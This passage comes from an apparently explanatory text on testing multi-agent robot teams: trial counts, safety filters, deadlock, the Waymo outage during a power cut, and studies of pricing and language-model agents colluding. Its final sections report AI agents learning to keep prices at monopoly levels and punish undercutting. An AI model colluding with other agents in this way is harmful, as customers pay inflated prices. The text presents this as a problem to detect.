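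The order matters because a team whose members collide with each other in step 2 will probably also collide with new partners in step 3, and the step 3 result then provides little evidence about conventions.

Step 3 needs several separately trained teams. If two conventions are equally likely, a second team will match the first by chance half the time, but five other teams will all match it by chance only 3% of the time. Economists use the same test on pricing programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs, then gave them random partners from other pairs to find out whether each program had learned a strategy of its own or only a pattern that worked with its training partner.

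For step 5, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) provides a method that would suit any simulator. Tran and Yu save the state of a simulated market, copy it together with all the random draws to come, and force one agent to deviate in the copy for one period. Any later difference between the two runs should come from the deviation. They also compared copies in which no agent deviated. Language models that they ran on their own server gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, but models they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45%. A robot developer should run this comparison without a deviation first, because a simulator with hidden randomness will produce differences unrelated to the deviation.

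### How many trials are enough

The two-arm trial succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, which are too few to establish a 95% success rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends for certifying learned policies, runs from 75% to 99.9%. It contains every true success rate at which 19 or more successes and 19 or fewer successes would each have a probability of at least 2.5%. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that even 20 successes in 20 attempts would raise the lower limit only to 83.2%.

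When there are no failures at all, the arithmetic is simple. If each trial fails with probability *p*, then *n* trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, which is about 3/*n*. (This is a one-sided limit, so it is slightly less strict than the interval above.)

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Time at two minutes per trial |
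|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 40 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 3.3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 42 days, day and night |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the last row to about 47,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a building with 1,000 encounters a day would have a failure every ten days on average.

Testing rare situations separately takes far fewer trials. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a person pushing a trolley backwards out of a side aisle. If the robots fail in 10% of those encounters, that situation alone causes 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. About 30 staged trials without a failure would show that the rate is below 10%. A developer who waited for the situation to arise by chance would need about 30,000 encounters to see it 30 times, and would have a 90% chance of not seeing it at all in the first 100.

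Comparing two versions of a team also takes fewer trials if both face the same scenarios. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses shared scenarios to find how little robots can communicate and still succeed. Suppose an old team fails in 21 of 200 scenarios and a new one in 29. If each team faced a separate set of scenarios, equally good teams would differ at least this much about 23% of the time. Now suppose they faced the same scenarios, and both teams failed in 20, only the new team failed in 9, and only the old team failed in 1. Equally good teams would split the ten scenarios in which only one team failed at least this unevenly only 2% of the time.

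### When trials repeat each other

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every simulated run. Independence is harder to achieve with real robots, and *Physical AI* warns that trials may share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation.

A developer could reach 30,000 trials by running each of 300 scenes 100 times. If the scene fully determines the outcome, this amounts to only 300 trials, and a failure rate of 1% remains plausible. If outcomes within a scene have a correlation of only 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, leaving about 2,750. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% the developer hoped to show.

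Counting agents instead of runs causes the same problem. Eight robots in one aisle form 28 pairs, but they share a floor, a network and usually a policy, so one run without a collision is closer to one trial than to 28.

Correlated failures can also do more harm than independent ones at the same average rate. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stalls on one day in 1,000. If the cars stall independently, the city has about one stalled car a day. If they all stall for the same reason, the city has none for nearly three years and then 1,000 at once, which can block every road to a hospital.

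### Keeping the agents apart

Since testing can't rule out every failure, developers add safeguards that don't depend on what the team has learned.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation rule enforced at run time | Collisions | Accurate positions and known braking limits | Robots block each other |
| Common signal | Clashing choices of side or turn | Every agent receives it and reads it the same way | Visitors don't have it |
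| Safe stop | Harm from carrying on in an unfamiliar situation | Somewhere harmless to stop | Stopped robots block others |
| Handover to people | Errors that a person can spot in time | Enough staff and a working link | Many robots ask at once |
| Limits on place, team size or partners | Situations that testing didn't cover | A way to notice when the limit is near | Conditions change mid-task |

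A separation rule usually takes the form of a safety filter, like the one that keeps a furniture-carrying robot clear of an obstacle in Nguyen and colleagues' example. Many filters use a control barrier function. This starts from a margin *h*, such as the distance to the next vehicle minus the required minimum, and demands that

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) *h*(now).

With λ = 0.2, a margin of 5 metres may shrink to 4 metres in one step and to 3.2 in the next, but never to zero.

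A filter that looks only one step ahead can still let a car reach a position from which it cannot stop in time. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 10 metres per second and the filter acts every tenth of a second. The car closes 1 metre per step, so it still obeys the rule when the margin is 5 metres. But if it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to stop.

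In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) solve this by looking further ahead. Their filter predicts where every vehicle would go if all of them braked to a stop, and allows an action only if this emergency stop would still work afterwards. They tested it on ten unsafe driving policies, with 16 simulated cars on a real roundabout's map and 12 at an intersection. Each filter ran for 60 simulated minutes.

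| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Emergency braking per 1,000 actions | Cars arriving per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Looks ahead a fixed time | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Brakes whenever an action fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

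The filter in the third row had no collisions, but in 14 runs it reached a state from which its own emergency manoeuvre would have broken the safety margins. A collision count alone would have missed this. The policies had learned from rewards, but the filter needs only a policy's proposed action, so it could also correct a policy learned by imitation.

The guarantee holds only if every vehicle runs the filter and broadcasts its position and route without delay, so it doesn't cover pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

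The filter also doesn't account for right of way. Xu and colleagues replaced all 1,264 vehicles in recordings of the roundabout with filtered policies. There were no collisions, and the median journey fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because cars waited less to enter. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.89 seconds away, compared with 1.39 seconds for the policies. In one case, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second to let the other car in. This works when both cars have the same filter, but a person who expects entering cars to give way might not brake in time, so a separation rule doesn't replace the local convention.

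### What the filter hides

A team trained with a safety filter may come to depend on it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with a filter that corrected every unsafe action, then removed the filter. With a standard reinforcement learning method, 98% of episodes then ended in a collision. The filter had turned many dangerous proposed actions into the same safe action, so the robots had never learned that those proposed actions were dangerous.

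To fix this, they generate states in which robots are about to collide, compute the filter's action in each one, and train the policy to imitate those actions. The table shows the results without the filter for teams of three, as in training, and for teams of 16.

| How the policy learned | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, standard method | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
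| Rewards, using only the corrected actions | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Copying the filter near collisions | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both of the last two | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Like BLADES, this method queries an expert about states missing from ordinary recordings, but its expert is a program that it can query any number of times. Copying the filter prevented most collisions, while the rewards helped robots reach their goals.

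The version in the last row had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. Each of the six settings had 300 episodes, so a collision rate of up to 1% remains plausible in any one setting. In 17 of 18 flights with real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

A developer should therefore test the team with the filter both on and off, and record how often the filter corrects an action. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, further training with the filter on and a penalty for each correction lowered the share of corrected actions from 13.7% to 6.1%. It also reduced the collision rate with the filter off from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre.

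### Two safe robots that can't move

A filter can prevent a collision but cause a deadlock, in which robots stop short of their goals and stay there. Suppose two robots meet head-on at the minimum distance, and each wants to move forward at 1 metre per second. The filter rules out any forward movement and picks the permitted velocity closest to the intended one. Standing still differs from the intended velocity by 1 metre per second, while stepping sideways at 0.5 metres per second differs by √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12. Both robots therefore stand still, and they remain stuck because the calculation is the same at the next step.

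*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that such deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the pull towards the goal balances the push away from the other robot. A random nudge may not be enough, because the robots can fall back into deadlock (*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, 2019).

Something has to make the robots behave differently from each other. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) changes one robot's speed just enough for it to go through a doorway first. A shared signal or a fixed priority can also determine which robot goes first. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), which filters the plans of several diffusion policies, adds intermediate goals so that robots keep making progress. These methods assume that the other party follows the same scheme, so a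 robot that meets a person may still have to back away and wait.

Tests must count arrivals and waiting times as well as collisions, or a team that stands still all day will pass them.

### Stopping and asking for help

Stopping is safe only where a stationary vehicle does no harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 homes and businesses and put out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped, some in the middle of intersections, and other cars had to swerve round them.

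Handing decisions to people made the problem worse during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars got through 7,000 dark signals. But the power cut produced so many requests at once that cars stopped while staff worked through them, as Centro's *Here’s Why Waymo’s Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (2025) explains. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the mobile network also failed.

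A handover system with enough staff to handle separate failures can have far too few when the whole fleet fails at once. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can handle 40 requests a minute, which is plenty if 800 cars each request help a few times a day at random. If all 800 request help at once, the last car waits 20 minutes. A developer should test the system by making the whole fleet request help together and then cutting the link to the staff.

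Limiting where and how a team operates can keep it within the conditions it was tested in. In Gadipudi and colleagues' simulations, policies trained in teams of three had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but collided in 3.3% of episodes with 20 robots in random layouts. An operator could cap the team at eight, which is easy to enforce. A rule such as "only where traffic lights work" is harder to enforce because it needs a plan for cars that are already in the intersection when the lights go out.

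### Copying harm accurately

Learners can also do harm by perfectly reproducing the coordination of a recorded group that did harm. For example, a warehouse crew may save time by driving through a walkway whenever the supervisor is away, or two delivery drivers may take turns blocking a cycle lane. A team that copies either group perfectly has a value gap of zero, and may pass the partner swap because every copy has learned the same bad habit. The first step of the test procedure therefore has to include people outside the team, whose losses don't appear in any of the agents' rewards.

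Price collusion is the clearest case. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a standard simulated market in which two firms each pay 1 to make a product. If they compete, both charge 1.47 and together earn 44.6. If they act as a monopoly, both charge 1.93 and together earn 67.5, at their customers' expense.

A firm in such a cartel can gain by cheating. Under the market's formula, if one firm cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 and the other doesn't, the first firm's profit rises from about 34 to 41 and the other's falls to about 20. A cartel lasts only if its members expect to be punished for cheating, for example by a price war.

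Records of a successful cartel may contain no cheating and so no punishment. A clone trained on them would probably learn to charge the monopoly price of 1.93 but not how to respond when a rival undercuts it. Its regret gap would be large, which in this case is good for customers, because any rival willing to undercut could break the cartel. But if every firm used such a clone, none would undercut, and customers would pay the monopoly price.

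Tran and Yu found both kinds of agent among small language models that had learned from rewards. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. When copies of the same agent played each other, both kinds earned 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. After a forced price cut of 10%, the agents trained against the copying rival didn't react, while those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full. Only four of nine training runs produced agents that enforced the cartel, so this second result was fragile. Customers paid about the same either way, so a developer should measure prices to detect the harm and force a deviation to learn what sustains it.

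### Records, rewards and prompts

There is little direct evidence that agents learn to collude from records alone. Most of the experiments use rewards or prompts. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022), pricing programs learned from rewards to collude with their training partners, but returned to competitive prices when they met rivals that had trained separately. Imitation might remove this obstacle to collusion, because firms that train on the same industry's records could all start with the same convention.

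Prompts can strengthen or weaken collusion between language models. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts refined over several rounds made collusion more stable, and the collusion carried over to new markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices almost to cost.

Two studies come closer to learning from records. In one, *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), eight language-model agents saw a shared history of who had colluded and what each had earned. Colluders gained 20% if enough others joined in and lost 20% if not. When four were enough, 76.8% of the untrained agents' initial choices were to collude. The better of two training methods lowered this to 35.7%, but when collusion was easy, the rate rose again as agents saw others succeed. However, the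 history included rewards, and the agents read it in their prompts instead of training on it.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions to a cooperation game, using either self-interested or moral reasoning. The training also changed answers to very different questions. One question was about buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers, including a relative, to save more lives. The self-interested version's willingness to buy it was 20 out of 100, compared with 66 for the original model. But the worked solutions came from a formula rather than from people who had colluded.

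Regulators already treat the training records of deployed systems as part of the problem. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords. Fortune (2025) notes that landlords don't have to follow the recommendations. The software therefore resembles the mediator in a correlated equilibrium. The case doesn't establish that the software learned by imitation.

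Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models only on confidential data at least 12 months old, and would have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. Old data are less useful for matching a rival's current rent. But if landlords had kept rents high together for years, a model trained on last year's records would still learn to keep them high. To detect this, a developer needs a benchmark from outside the records, such as an estimate of what the rents would be if the landlords competed.
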